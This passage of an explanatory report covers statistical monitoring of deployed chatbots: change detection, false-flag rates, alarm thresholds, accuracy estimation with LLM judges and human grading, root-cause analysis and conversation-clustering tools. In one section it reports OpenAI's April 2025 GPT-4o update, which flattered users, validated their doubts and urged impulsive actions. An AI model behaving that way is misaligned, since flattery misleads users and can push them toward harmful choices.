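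Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, solve this by starting a new bet at every message. If every bet has a stake of 1, the method is an e-detector. If the stakes shrink and add up to 1 over the whole stream, the method limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm. They prove that their method's delay grows only with the logarithm of the time before the change, while the older method's delay can grow in proportion to that time.

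In the simulations, the mean of a stream of numbers rose by 1.2 standard deviations. When the change came at the latest point tested, the older method's median delay was about 350 times as long as the newer method's. Each run stopped at six times the time of the change, so the real difference may be larger. The simulations used a simpler version of the newer method than the one proved optimal. This version was very cautious. With a permitted false-alarm probability of 5%, it raised an alarm within 2,000 observations on only 1 of 1,000 unchanged streams.

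A whole-stream guarantee still makes late changes harder to detect, because later bets have tiny stakes. With the stakes that Bhattacharyya and Ramdas recommend, a bet that starts after a million messages has a stake of about 5 billionths and must grow about 4-billion-fold to reach a threshold of 20. Very early changes are also hard to detect when neither the old nor the new distribution is known in advance, because the few messages before the change are the only evidence of the old distribution, however many messages follow. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that no detector with a whole-stream guarantee can be certain to catch such a change.

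An e-detector's guarantee is probably the better choice for a monitor that will run for years and whose alarms only lead staff to read some messages. A whole-stream guarantee suits an alarm that triggers something drastic, such as taking the bot offline.

### Does chat traffic meet the assumptions?

An e-detector guarantees its average run length even when observations are dependent, as long as the factor averages at most 1 given everything that has happened so far. Chat traffic can easily violate this condition. Suppose a cold spell lasts several days, so that one high day raises the chance of another from 20% to 40%. After a high day, the factor in the shop's bet averages 0.4 × 2.5 + 0.6 × 0.625 = 1.375. The gambler now expects a profit although nothing has really changed, so the guarantee no longer holds.

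The shop can restore it by always assuming the worst case, a 40% chance of a high day. If it bets that 60% of days will be high after a change, the factors become 1.5 for a high day and 0.667 for any other day. They average 1 after a high day and less than 1 after other days. But if 60% of days do turn out to be high, the logarithm of M grows less than a quarter as fast as with the original bet. Saha and Ramdas also construct e-detectors for binary observations that each depend only on the one before.

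Conformal martingales are harder to use with chat. If customers ask about wiring mainly on Saturdays, the messages aren't exchangeable, because their order matters. An alarm would then be statistically correct but useless to the shop. Shuffling each week's messages before calculating the ranks removes the weekly cycle, but the shop has to wait until the week is over. Keeping one message per customer per week removes most of the dependence between one person's messages. Neither step removes differences between weeks, such as those caused by the weather.

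The shop should treat the theoretical threshold as a starting point and run the detector on several months of old logs that staff have checked. If the detector raises many more alarms than the theory allows, the threshold is too low for that traffic.

### Why most flags on single messages are wrong

A detector that flags single messages faces a different problem, because the messages it looks for are rare. Suppose 0.1% of the larger company's million daily messages come from a poorly covered region, and the detector flags 95% of those and 2% of the rest. Each day it produces:

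- 1,000 × 0.95 = 950 true flags
- 999,000 × 0.02 = 19,980 false flags

Only 4.5% of the flags are correct. At two minutes per flag, reading them all would take about 700 hours a day, or a full day's work for 87 people.

This detector is better than most described earlier. Its AUROC is about 0.996 if both groups' scores are normally distributed with equal variance. AUROC doesn't depend on how rare the positive cases are, so a high value doesn't rule out this problem. If the region grew to 1% of traffic, 32% of the same detector's flags would be correct.

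Under the same assumption about the scores, a stricter threshold that flags only 0.1% of ordinary messages would still catch 73% of those from the poorly covered region. The company would get 729 true flags and 999 false ones, and reading all of them would take 58 hours.

Suppose ten reviewers can read 2,400 flags a day between them. At the looser threshold, they could read about 11% of the flags. If they picked them at random, they would see 109 of the 950 true ones. At the stricter threshold, they could read every flag and would see all 729 true ones. Reading the highest-scoring flags first would avoid most of this loss if the scores rank messages well.

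False flags also accumulate over a conversation. With a 2% rate per message, a customer who sends ten ordinary messages has an 18% chance of at least one false flag if the errors are independent. They often won't be, because someone who writes in an unusual dialect may be flagged repeatedly.

### Alarm fatigue

People who see many false alarms tend to respond more slowly, check less carefully or stop responding, which is called alarm fatigue. At the looser threshold, a reviewer would see about 21 false flags for every true one. A reviewer who dismissed every flag unread would be right 95% of the time, so the share of correct decisions is a poor measure of a reviewer's attention.

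The company can measure reviewers' attention by secretly adding flagged messages whose correct handling it already knows. If reviewers act on 90% of these in a quiet week and 60% in a busy one, the extra flags from a looser threshold are making them miss more, and the detector's detection rate doesn't include those misses. Fatigue won't explain all the errors, as the disagreements between the two judges of Bing Copilot conversations suggest, so the company should also test reviewers when they have few flags to read.

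Having a language model read the flags first would save time, but it could add its own errors, as when models misclassified honest recruiters as fraudsters.

### An expected-cost rule for alarms on traffic

An operator can choose a threshold by adding up the expected costs. For alarms on traffic, the average cost per day is roughly

c/b + λ × (h × delay + m × H),

where

- c is the cost of investigating a false alarm, and b is the average run length in days
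- λ is the number of real shifts per day
- h is the harm that an undetected shift does each day
- m is the share of shifts that the detector or the staff miss entirely, and H is the total harm from such a shift.

With an e-detector, the delay is roughly ln(b)/g, where g is the daily growth of the logarithm of M after a change. If m doesn't depend on the threshold, the cost is lowest at

b = c × g / (λ × h).

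Suppose an investigation costs the shop $400, harmful shifts occur twice a year, each does $100 of harm a day until someone notices, and g is 0.223. The best average run length is about 163 days, and the delay is about 23 days. If the harm were $1,000 a day, the best average run length would be 16 days and the delay about 13 days. Ten times as much daily harm justifies ten times as many false alarms, but the shop detects the shift only ten days sooner. An operator who needs a much shorter delay has to find a signal that responds more strongly to the shift, which increases g.

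With a run length of 163 days, the shop gets about two false alarms a year along with its two real ones. With a run length of 16 days, it gets about 22 false alarms a year, so only 8% of its alarms are real. If alarm fatigue leads staff to ignore alarms, m rises and the shorter run length may no longer be worthwhile.

### How the response changes the threshold

For a single message, let p be the probability that a message with a given score comes from the poorly covered region. Responding is worthwhile if the harm it is expected to prevent exceeds its expected cost:

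p × e × C > r + (1 − p) × W.

Here C is the average harm if the bot answers such a message as usual, e is the share of that harm the response prevents, r is the cost of handling any flag, and W is the extra cost of treating an ordinary customer this way. Rearranging gives the lowest probability at which the response is worthwhile:

p = (r + W) / (e × C + W).

The table applies this to the larger company, with C set at $20. The other costs are also invented, and the last two columns use the same assumption about the scores as before.

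| Response | e | r | W | Lowest p | True flags a day | False flags a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log for later study | 1% | $0.001 | $0 | 0.5% | 921 | 11,100 |
| Staff review the same day | 50% | $1 | $0 | 10% | 718 | 890 |
| Transfer to a staff member | 90% | $5 | $1 | 32% | 576 | 230 |
| Block | 70% | $0 | $10 | 42% | 529 | 140 |

Logging takes so few resources that it is worth doing even when nearly all the flags are wrong. Blocking needs much stronger evidence because it turns away customers whom the bot would have served well. It also prevents less harm than a transfer in this example, since a customer with a real problem still gets no answer. The lowest p applies to a message at the threshold, and most flagged messages score higher. With same-day review, for example, 45% of all flags are correct.

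Delay and fatigue both reduce e. If tired reviewers missed more of the true flags and review therefore prevented 30% of the harm instead of 50%, the lowest worthwhile p would rise from 10% to 17%, and the company should then send its reviewers fewer flags.

The cost of a needless block or transfer, W, is the hardest number to estimate. Complaints understate it because many customers leave without complaining. Where a wrong answer would do little harm, the company could let the bot answer a random 5% of flagged requests as usual. Staff could later identify the ordinary requests in that group and among those that were blocked or transferred. Comparing how many of those customers in each group bought something or came back would give an estimate of W. The company shouldn't do this with questions about gas or chest pain. For those, C is far more than $20, so a transfer is worthwhile at a much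 lower probability.

One detector can support several responses. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026), which describes a software package that includes conformal martingales, separates the alarm from the decision about what to do next. The larger company could likewise use one outlier score with a different threshold for each response, so that it logs thousands of messages a day, sends several hundred to reviewers and blocks very few. When a traffic alarm shows that a poorly covered region is growing, the same score implies a higher p, so the company can lower all of these thresholds without changing the detector.

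## Whether a shift in the inputs means worse answers

A drift alarm matters to the heater shop only if the bot answers the new messages worse than the old ones. Seegmiller and Preum used their LENS framework to test whether a shift in inputs leads to worse answers on a large set of real chat prompts.

### The LENS experiments

The prompts came from WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations with OpenAI models from April 2023 to May 2024. People got free access to the models in return for sharing their chats. Seegmiller and Preum kept the first prompt and reply from each English conversation and removed exact duplicates, which left 479,000 pairs. They divided these in three ways:

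- by time, into 12 equal periods
- by user group, according to how early people joined and how many prompts they sent a day
- by place, into nine cities, states and regions, such as California, Paris and Tokyo

Training on one part of the data and testing on another gave 192 settings: 64 for time, 56 for user groups and 72 for places. The researchers fine-tuned three base models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on each of 27 training sets, which made 81 "shifted" models. In each setting, they compared the shifted model with a matched model fine-tuned on data from the same part as the test prompts. For example, a model fine-tuned on prompts from Tokyo and one fine-tuned on prompts from California both answered 100 Californian prompts. GPT-4o then picked the better reply to each prompt or declared a tie.

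Their main measure of shift was MAUVE, which Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, designed for comparing machine-written text with human text. It takes the two sets' histograms over shared clusters, P and Q, mixes them, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q, and measures how far each is from the mixture:

x = exp(−c × KL(Q, R)) and y = exp(−c × KL(P, R)),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and c is a scaling constant. Each λ between 0 and 1 gives one point (x, y), and MAUVE is the area under the curve through these points. If P and Q are identical, both divergences are 0, the curve reaches the corner (1, 1), and the area is 1. A score of 1 therefore means no shift. Suppose there are two clusters, with shares of 90% and 10% in one set and 50% each in the other. With λ = 0.5 and c = 5, the point is (0.65, 0.56), well inside the corner. Using the mixture avoids a problem with comparing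 P and Q directly, which gives an infinite divergence if one set has a cluster that the other lacks.

Random splits of the WildChat prompts had an average MAUVE of 0.96, slightly below 1 because two finite samples always differ a little. The real shifts gave these averages:

| Kind of shift | MAUVE | Shifted model lost | Shifted model won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
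| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

Larger shifts in the prompts did not consistently do more harm. Prompts differed less between user groups than between time periods, yet the shifted model lost about twice as often across user groups as across time. The three other measures that Seegmiller and Preum used also put user groups closer together than time periods, so this result isn't specific to MAUVE. Prompts differed far more between places than between user groups, but the loss rates were almost the same. Tokyo and California had a MAUVE of 0.54, the same as the average for time, yet the model trained on Tokyo's prompts lost 77% of its comparisons on California's.

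MAUVE was more informative within one kind of shift. As the gap between the training and test periods grew, MAUVE fell and the loss rate rose. The 77% for Tokyo and California was also better than the average for places. An operator might therefore use MAUVE to rank similar shifts, but not to estimate how much quality will drop.

The "73% average loss" in the paper's abstract is the share of comparisons that the shifted models lost, averaged over all settings. It doesn't mean that quality fell by 73% or that 73% of the answers were bad, because a reply can lose by a small margin. Leaving out ties, two equally good models would each lose half of their comparisons. The shifted models lost about 54% when the shift was over time and 98% when it was between user groups.

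### How far these results reach

Part of the gap between 44% and 87% probably comes from the data the matched models trained on. For shifts over time, the matched model trained on every period up to and including the test period, so its data overlapped with the shifted model's. In one setting, the shifted model trained on periods 0 to 2 and the matched model on periods 0 to 5, so about half of the matched model's data came from periods the shifted model had also seen, and only about a sixth came from the test period. For shifts between user groups or places, all of the matched model's data came from the same group or place as the test prompts, which gave it a much larger advantage.

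Repeated templates may also have helped the matched models. Removing exact duplicates leaves prompts that reuse the same wording with different details. Seegmiller and Preum noticed such templates among people who sent many prompts, and one template appeared several times in the small sample they read. A matched model trained on near-copies of the test prompts would have learned what format the user wanted. The researchers kept the test prompts out of the training data, but apparently not other prompts by the same people.

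Templates probably don't explain the whole gap. People who sent few prompts wrote more varied ones, yet the loss rate between user groups had a standard deviation of only 4 percentage points. A stricter experiment would put all of each person's prompts in either the training set or the test set. It would also compare two models head to head, trained on separate samples from the same group, to show how often a model loses when there is no shift.

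The results are most relevant to a company that fine-tunes a small model on its own customers' prompts and then gains a new group of customers. LENS started from base models and gave each a single light round of fine-tuning on 5,000 or 10,000 prompts. A general chat model has learned from far more varied requests, so the same shift would probably harm it less. The 14-billion-parameter model did no better than the 7-billion one, but that is a narrow range of sizes. The loss rates show that training on matching data would have produced better answers, but they don't show that the shifted models answered new prompts worse than old ones.

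### Two worlds with the same messages

Even a perfect measure of shift couldn't show whether accuracy has fallen. Suppose questions about home batteries grow to 3% of the shop's traffic, and the bot always replies that the heaters can run from one. If most home batteries can't supply enough power, the reply is wrong, and accuracy is 3 percentage points lower than if it were right. But customers would send the same messages in either case, and the bot would give the same replies with the same confidence. Any monitor that uses only these messages and replies must therefore give the same result in both cases.

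Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this argument in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. They imagine an analyst who knows the complete distributions of old inputs with their right answers and of new inputs without them. If the analyst assumes nothing about the model, they can work out its accuracy on the new inputs only if these distributions, together with some assumption about the shift, determine the right answers to those inputs. So no method of estimating accuracy without labels works for every kind of shift.

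Knowing that the shift is one of two standard kinds isn't enough either. Suppose the bot decides whether a customer's heater is faulty. At first, 20% of the heaters are faulty. Customers mention a smell in 90% of the faulty cases and 10% of the others, and the bot says "faulty" whenever they do. It is wrong 10% of the time. Then the share of customers who mention a smell rises from 26% to 50%. There are two possible explanations:

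- Under covariate shift, a smell indicates a fault as often as before. The bot's error rate rises to 17%, because it was already wrong about 31% of the customers who mentioned a smell, and there are now more of them.
- Under label shift, more heaters are faulty, but faulty and normal heaters each produce a smell as often as before. Half of the heaters are now faulty, and the error rate stays at 10%.

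The unlabelled messages can't show which explanation is right.

### What each method assumes

Methods that estimate accuracy without new labels fill this gap with an assumption:

| Method | What it needs to be true |
|---|---|
| Reweight old graded answers to match the new mix of messages | The right answer to each message hasn't changed, and every kind of new message also occurs among the old ones |
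| Reweight old graded answers to match the new mix of right answers | Messages with a given right answer look the same as before |
| Average the model's confidence | Confidence still matches accuracy on the new messages |
| Count the answers above a confidence threshold | The threshold that gave the right accuracy on old data still does |
| Predict accuracy from the size of the shift | The new shift follows the same line as earlier shifts with known accuracy |

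Garg and colleagues proposed the threshold method. Suppose staff found that 8% of old answers were wrong, and 8% of old answers had confidence below 0.6. If 13% of this month's answers fall below 0.6, the method estimates that 87% of them are right. In tests on image and text datasets, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. But it gives the same estimate in both battery worlds, so it must be wrong in at least one.

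The LENS results show how the last method in the table can fail. A line fitted to shifts over time would predict a loss rate of roughly 44% at a MAUVE of 0.54, far below the 77% for Tokyo and California.

Confidence can also become less reliable when the inputs change. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested confidence scores on maths problems in languages that the calibration data did not include. The calibration error was 0.14 for the model's own token probabilities and 0.08 for the paper's method. Agreement between answers isn't a safe substitute for labels because it can increase even when the answers are consistently wrong, as *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) warns. In Şenol's 100-turn dialogues, for example, the model's repeated replies became more alike while nearly all of them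 were wrong.

*Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes shifts involving information that a human reader could find in the text but a language model doesn't capture. A correction based on the model's representation of the text doesn't account for that part of the shift.

### How many graded answers a 5-point drop takes

The alternative is to grade some of the new answers. Suppose the bot used to answer 90% of questions correctly, and the shop wants to detect a fall to 85%. It will check once, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the fall. If the shop knows the old accuracy precisely, the number of graded answers it needs is

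n = (1.645 × √(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.842 × √(0.85 × 0.15))² / 0.05²,

or about 250. At ten graded answers a day, this takes 25 days. If the old accuracy also comes from a sample, the shop needs about 540 answers from each period.

Most of the effort in random grading goes to routine questions. In the earlier example, the bot answered 96% of order questions correctly but only 60% of medical and legal ones. Grading 30 of each would usually make the difference obvious. A drift detector can show which messages to grade, though not whether the answers are wrong. To estimate overall accuracy, the shop would then weight each group's accuracy by its share of the traffic.

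Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, found the same advantage in simulated monitoring that used a language model's scores instead of human grades. When quality fell slightly in only one topic, a monitor that tracked each topic separately detected the change, while one that pooled all topics never did with the same number of scored answers.

### Tests that alarm only on harmful shifts

If staff grade answers continuously, they need a test that allows for repeated checking. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, designed one that ignores harmless shifts:

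1. Grade a reference sample and calculate an upper confidence bound on the old error rate.
2. After each new graded answer, calculate a lower bound on the new error rate that is valid at all times at once.
3. Raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus a tolerance.

The test limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, and it allows grades to arrive late. In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas blurred images of handwritten digits, drew zigzags on them or moved the digits within the frame. Of these changes, only the last consistently raised a classifier's error by more than the tolerance of 10 percentage points, although it looks the mildest to a person. An ordinary two-sample test would probably have raised an alarm for all three.

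With 1,000 reference examples, the upper bound on the error rate in one simulation was about 2.5 points above the measured rate. With a tolerance of 5 points, the error rate would have to rise about 7.5 points before an alarm became likely. Detecting a 5-point rise therefore requires a smaller tolerance or a larger reference sample.

When the error rate varies over time, the test tracks its average since monitoring began, so a long good period delays the alarm, as it does with DDM. Suppose the bot's error rate is 8% for 1,000 graded answers and then doubles to 16%. The average doesn't exceed 13% until staff have graded about 1,670 more answers. Starting a new test at every observation solves this, but then the guarantee covers only the average time before a false alarm. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) derives a detection delay that shrinks as the increase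 in error grows.

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) adapt this test for cases where nobody grades new answers. They train a second model on old graded examples to predict where the first model makes large errors. They then choose a cutoff above which most of its predictions of large errors are correct, and track the share of new inputs that score above it. The second model can be inaccurate as long as it usually ranks bad cases above good ones.

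The guarantee against false alarms assumes that wrong warnings don't become more common than they were in the old data. At the shop, this assumption would fail if more customers started asking a question that the second model wrongly rates as difficult. Even if the assumption holds, the test can miss harm. For example, if the refund period changes, the second model will still rate refund questions as easy.

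Amoukou and colleagues tested the method on US census data, with models trained in one state in 2014 and used in other states and later years. It detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and only 1.9% of its alarms were false. A simpler version, which tracked the average predicted error, detected 1% of them. The method therefore seems useful as an early warning, but the absence of an alarm would be weak evidence that the answers are still good.

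### Using a language model as the judge

A language model can grade thousands of answers cheaply, but its mistakes distort the result. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe a judge by two numbers: its sensitivity q₁, the share of right answers it accepts, and its specificity q₀, the share of wrong answers it rejects. If the true accuracy is θ, the expected share of answers that the judge accepts is

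p = (q₁ + q₀ − 1) × θ + (1 − q₀).

With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, the factor in front of θ is 0.6. A fall in accuracy from 90% to 85% then appears as a fall from 84% to 81%. Detecting this smaller drop takes about 970 judged answers instead of 250. That is less than a day of the shop's traffic, so a steady bias of this kind is a minor problem.

If the judge's bias changes with the traffic, it can hide the drop completely. Suppose accuracy falls to 85% because customers are asking more medical questions, and the judge is also worse at spotting wrong medical answers. If its overall specificity falls from 0.7 to 0.5, it accepts 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.5 = 84% of the answers, the same as before. A judge that becomes stricter can also produce an apparent drop when accuracy hasn't fallen.

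Lee and colleagues correct the bias by estimating q₁ and q₀ from answers that people have also graded, then solving the formula for θ:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1).

This correction works under a shift if the judge's mistakes depend only on whether an answer is right. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that they can also depend on other things, such as which model wrote the answer. Fiedler measured judges by q₁ + q₀ − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's. On maths, it scored 0.40 and 0.52. In one comparison, reusing one model's correction for the other led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model was more accurate. The shop should therefore have staff grade some of the new answers too, instead of relying on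 a correction calculated from old answers.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a judge with a small stream of human grades. In its simplest form, their estimate is

error rate = judge's error rate on ungraded answers + (human − judge) error rate on graded answers.

For example, the judge might mark 19% of the ungraded answers wrong. On a separate sample that staff also graded, it might mark 18% wrong while staff mark 14% wrong. The estimated error rate is then 19 + (14 − 18) = 15%. The correction uses current answers, so it stays valid when the traffic changes, as long as staff choose the graded answers at random.

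Zhang and colleagues tested this on a small question-answering model, with one true label and 15 judged answers at each step. They added harder questions from step 200, and the error rate passed the permitted level at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with about step 530 for a test using only the true labels. Better judges shortened the delay, and with the strongest one the alarm came at about step 450. These reductions in delay were modest, and the test allowed a fairly high 25% chance of a false alarm.

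The judge may also change when its provider updates it. Li suggests keeping a fixed set of human-graded answers and having the current judge rescore them at regular intervals. The shop's traffic can't affect these scores, so a change in them means that the judge has changed. When Li replaced one version of Gemini with another, the method detected the change in all 60 runs and never attributed the change to the system that the judge was scoring. A common alternative, repeating an ordinary statistical test on a rolling window, raised an alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed. However, Li's fixed answers wouldn't reveal that a judge is bad at a new kind of question, because they cover only old kinds.

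### User feedback

Customers' reactions are another source of evidence. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) includes human corrections among the signals an operator can monitor for changes. The shop could count negative ratings, complaints and requests to speak to a person.

Customer feedback is a very weak judge of whether answers are right. Suppose customers give a negative rating to 2% of wrong answers and 0.5% of right ones. If accuracy falls from 90% to 85%, the share of answers with a negative rating rises only from 0.65% to 0.725%. The shop would need about 74,000 answers to detect this reliably, which would take 37 days at 2,000 answers a day. Grading 250 answers would take 25 days, even at ten a day.

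The ratings can also change for other reasons. A redesigned rating button may double the number of clicks, and customers may blame the bot for a late delivery that it described correctly. Customers can't report a mistake they haven't noticed, such as an outdated refund period. Feedback is therefore better for finding individual conversations to read than for estimating accuracy.

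## Finding the cause of an alarm and responding to it

After an alarm, the shop's staff have to find out which messages differ from the reference data, why they differ, and whether the bot answers them badly. It makes sense to look first for faults in the monitoring, because they would make every later check misleading, and then for changes the shop made, which staff can check in minutes.

### The order of checks

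| Possible cause, in order | Pattern that points to it |
|---|---|
| Logging or embedding change | every segment shifts at the same moment, or a fixed set of test sentences gets new embeddings |
| New system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) or model version | later messages in a conversation change, but opening messages don't |
| Calendar effect | the same change appeared a week or a year earlier |
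| A few heavy users | the change disappears when each customer counts only once |
| New user population | new customers' messages differ from the reference, but existing customers' don't |
| News event | many unrelated customers, old and new, suddenly raise the same subject in their own words |
| Abuse | many accounts send messages with nearly the same wording or structure |

Even large operators have to allow for changes in logging. OpenAI bases its Signals statistics on ChatGPT use on a monthly sample of messages. It weights each day's messages to correct for changes in the logging system, though the effect is minor.

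Opening messages help with the second check because customers write them before they see a reply. If a new model gives vague answers, extra complaints such as "That's not what I asked" will appear from the second message onwards.

News and abuse can both bring many accounts to one subject within a day, so staff have to compare the wording of the messages to tell which is the cause. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a group of accounts that all asked Claude, Anthropic's chat model, for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the pattern across accounts led Anthropic to investigate and remove the accounts. Another group used the same complex prompt structure to get sexually explicit role-play.

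### Failures that began with the operator's own changes

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), results had looked good on the company's test sets and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. Early use and user feedback over the next two days made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the old model the next day, which took about 24 hours.

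User ratings were probably part of the cause. The update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, which can favour agreeable answers. Trials of this kind used the same ratings to judge the result. OpenAI also noted that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use hadn't been a primary focus. A detector that reads only users' messages couldn't have found the flattery, but it might have shown that requests for personal advice were growing and needed their own tests.

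Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, got worse in March and April 2026 because of three separate changes, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*:

| Change | In effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | answers seemed less intelligent |
| Bug that deleted the model's earlier reasoning at every turn | 26 March to 10 April | forgetful, repetitive answers in sessions that had been idle for over an hour |
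| Length limits in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | worse code |

Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first couldn't easily tell the complaints from normal variation in feedback. Its staff didn't reproduce the problems in their own use, and neither did its tests. The company credits users who sent reports or posted reproducible examples. Later, it used a broader set of tests to measure the effect of removing each line from the system prompt, and one test showed a 3% drop. Meanwhile, several users said they had cancelled their subscriptions, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a status log of an earlier decline in the quality of Claude's answers, also refers to more than one root cause.

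Faults that affect only some conversations are hard to detect in averages over all users. Suppose a bug affects 10% of conversations and lowers accuracy in them from 90% to 80%. Overall accuracy then falls by only 1 percentage point. Detecting that fall would take about 5,700 graded answers, by the formula used earlier for a 5-point drop, but about 70 would be enough if they all came from affected conversations. Operators should therefore log the model version, system prompt and settings with every conversation, so that staff can compare conversations with and without a particular change.

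### Working one alarm through to a cause

Suppose the shop's outlier flag marks 29, 28, 31 and 30 messages on four consecutive days instead of the usual 20, and CUSUM raises an alarm on the fourth. That makes 118 flags in about 8,000 messages, where staff would expect 80. They go through the first four checks:

- The number of messages is normal, and the embeddings of the fixed test sentences haven't moved.
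- Nobody has changed the system prompt or the model, and flags have also risen among opening messages.
- The same weekdays in earlier weeks had the usual number of flags.
- The 118 flags come from 112 customers, so a few heavy users can't explain the rise.

To see what is new, staff train classifiers to distinguish these 8,000 messages from 8,000 reference messages. They divide the data into five parts and score each part with a classifier trained on the other four, so no classifier scores a message it was trained on. Then they read the 50 messages the classifiers rate most typical of the new traffic and find that 33 are about tents or campervans. Reading the 50 most typical of the old traffic would show whether a subject has disappeared.

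Staff also need to know how much each subject has grown. They cluster the old and new messages together, so that a new subject can form its own cluster, and count both kinds in each one. If the two samples are the same size, a simple growth score is

(new − old) / √(new + old),

which is roughly the number of standard deviations between the observed difference and zero. Three of the shop's 100 clusters might look like this:

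| Cluster | Old messages | New messages | Growth score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery dates | 2,400 | 2,520 | 1.7 |
| Gift cards | 0 | 3 | 1.7 |
| Camping | 4 | 78 | 8.2 |

Delivery dates would rank first by raw increase, and gift cards by the ratio of new to old. With 100 clusters, chance alone would rarely produce any score above about 3.3, and only camping scores higher than that.

Next, staff compare user segments. Existing customers ask about camping no more often than before. Nearly all the new questions come from first-time visitors, most of whom followed a link from a camping website that had just reviewed one of the shop's small heaters. The cause is therefore a new user population. A product recall would have brought questions from existing customers too, and organised abuse would probably have repeated the same wording.

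Finally, staff grade 40 of the bot's answers about camping and find 22 wrong, when its usual error rate of 10% would give about four. The bot has been recommending the heater for tents because the product description says it suits small spaces.

### Examining conversations in bulk

A company with millions of users has far too many conversations for staff to read, and many contain private details. Anthropic built Clio, which it now calls Anthropic Insights, to summarise them in five steps:

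1. A language model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what the user wants, and leaves out private details.
2. The system embeds the answers and groups similar ones into clusters.
3. A model writes a title and summary for each cluster.
4. The system drops clusters with too few conversations or accounts, and a model removes any whose summary still contains private information.
5. The system arranges the clusters in a hierarchy for analysts to browse.

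Analysts can colour the clusters by growth rate and see how the make-up of each one changes over time. Anthropic used Clio to look for unexpected problems after releasing a model that could operate a computer, and again before the 2024 US elections. In Tamkin and colleagues' test on 19,476 synthetic conversations with known subjects, Clio put 94% in the right category. They estimated that processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a month of the shop's traffic, roughly 27,000 conversations, would have cost about $13.

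Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that clusters from separate months are hard to compare, because two runs on the same data produce different clusters. It recommends using fixed categories to measure how common something is, and clusters to learn what each category contains. The categories also need an option such as "nothing notable", because a model asked what went wrong in each conversation will name a fault even where there was none.

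The wording of the questions also matters, and mistakes are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. In 2026, three outside research groups used the system to study about 250,000 conversations each. They first tested their questions on WildChat, where they could check the answers against the text. WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and this distribution shift caused some questions that had worked on WildChat to produce misleading categories on Claude's traffic (Anthropic, 2026).

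OpenAI's Signals statistics, which *Signals individual data* (OpenAI, 2026) extends to September 2026, use fixed categories. In the first release, automated classifiers sorted 100,000 messages a month, and no researcher read them. Fixed categories make months comparable, but the classifiers have to put a new kind of request under an old label or "Other".

OpenAI also adds random noise to its counts to make the statistics differentially private, which limits how much any one message can affect them. Formally, for any two datasets that differ by one record, and any set of possible results E,

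P(result in E, first dataset) ≤ e^ε × P(result in E, second dataset) + δ.

Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger privacy. OpenAI uses ε = 2, so apart from the tiny δ, one message can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most 7.4.

Clio has no such guarantee. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed, through an attack on a local copy, that layered protections like Clio's can leak private details. Anthropic considers the attack impractical against its live system.

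A formal privacy guarantee can remove much of the detail an investigator needs. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, built a differentially private system similar to Clio and compared its summaries with those of a simplified Clio. When they tightened the privacy settings, lowering ε for the clustering step from 10 to 2, the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300, and the private summaries' coverage of the simplified Clio's topics fell from 72% to 8%. A language model judging individual conversations still preferred the private summaries in 62% to 70% of comparisons, so summaries can be rated well even when many topics are missing.

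### What minimum cluster sizes hide

A poorly covered region often starts small, and minimum cluster sizes hide small groups. Suppose the shop summarised its 900 daily conversations with a minimum of 100 per cluster. A new kind of request that made up 1% of conversations would stay hidden for 11 days, and one that made up 0.1% would stay hidden for nearly four months. Either could stay hidden longer if the model described similar requests in different ways and split them between clusters. Anthropic merges some clusters that are too small to release, so a new request may get a label that describes something else. Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially to protect privacy.

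OpenAI has also limited what it reports about small groups. Its 2025 study of ChatGPT use returned results only for groups of 100 or more users, according to United Nations University. A chart in OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* leaves out languages with fewer than a million active users, so it can't show a change among speakers of those languages.

Sampling can also hide rare requests. At 2.5 billion messages a day, a request that makes up one message in 100,000 arrives 25,000 times a day, but a monthly sample of 100,000 messages would contain it about once.

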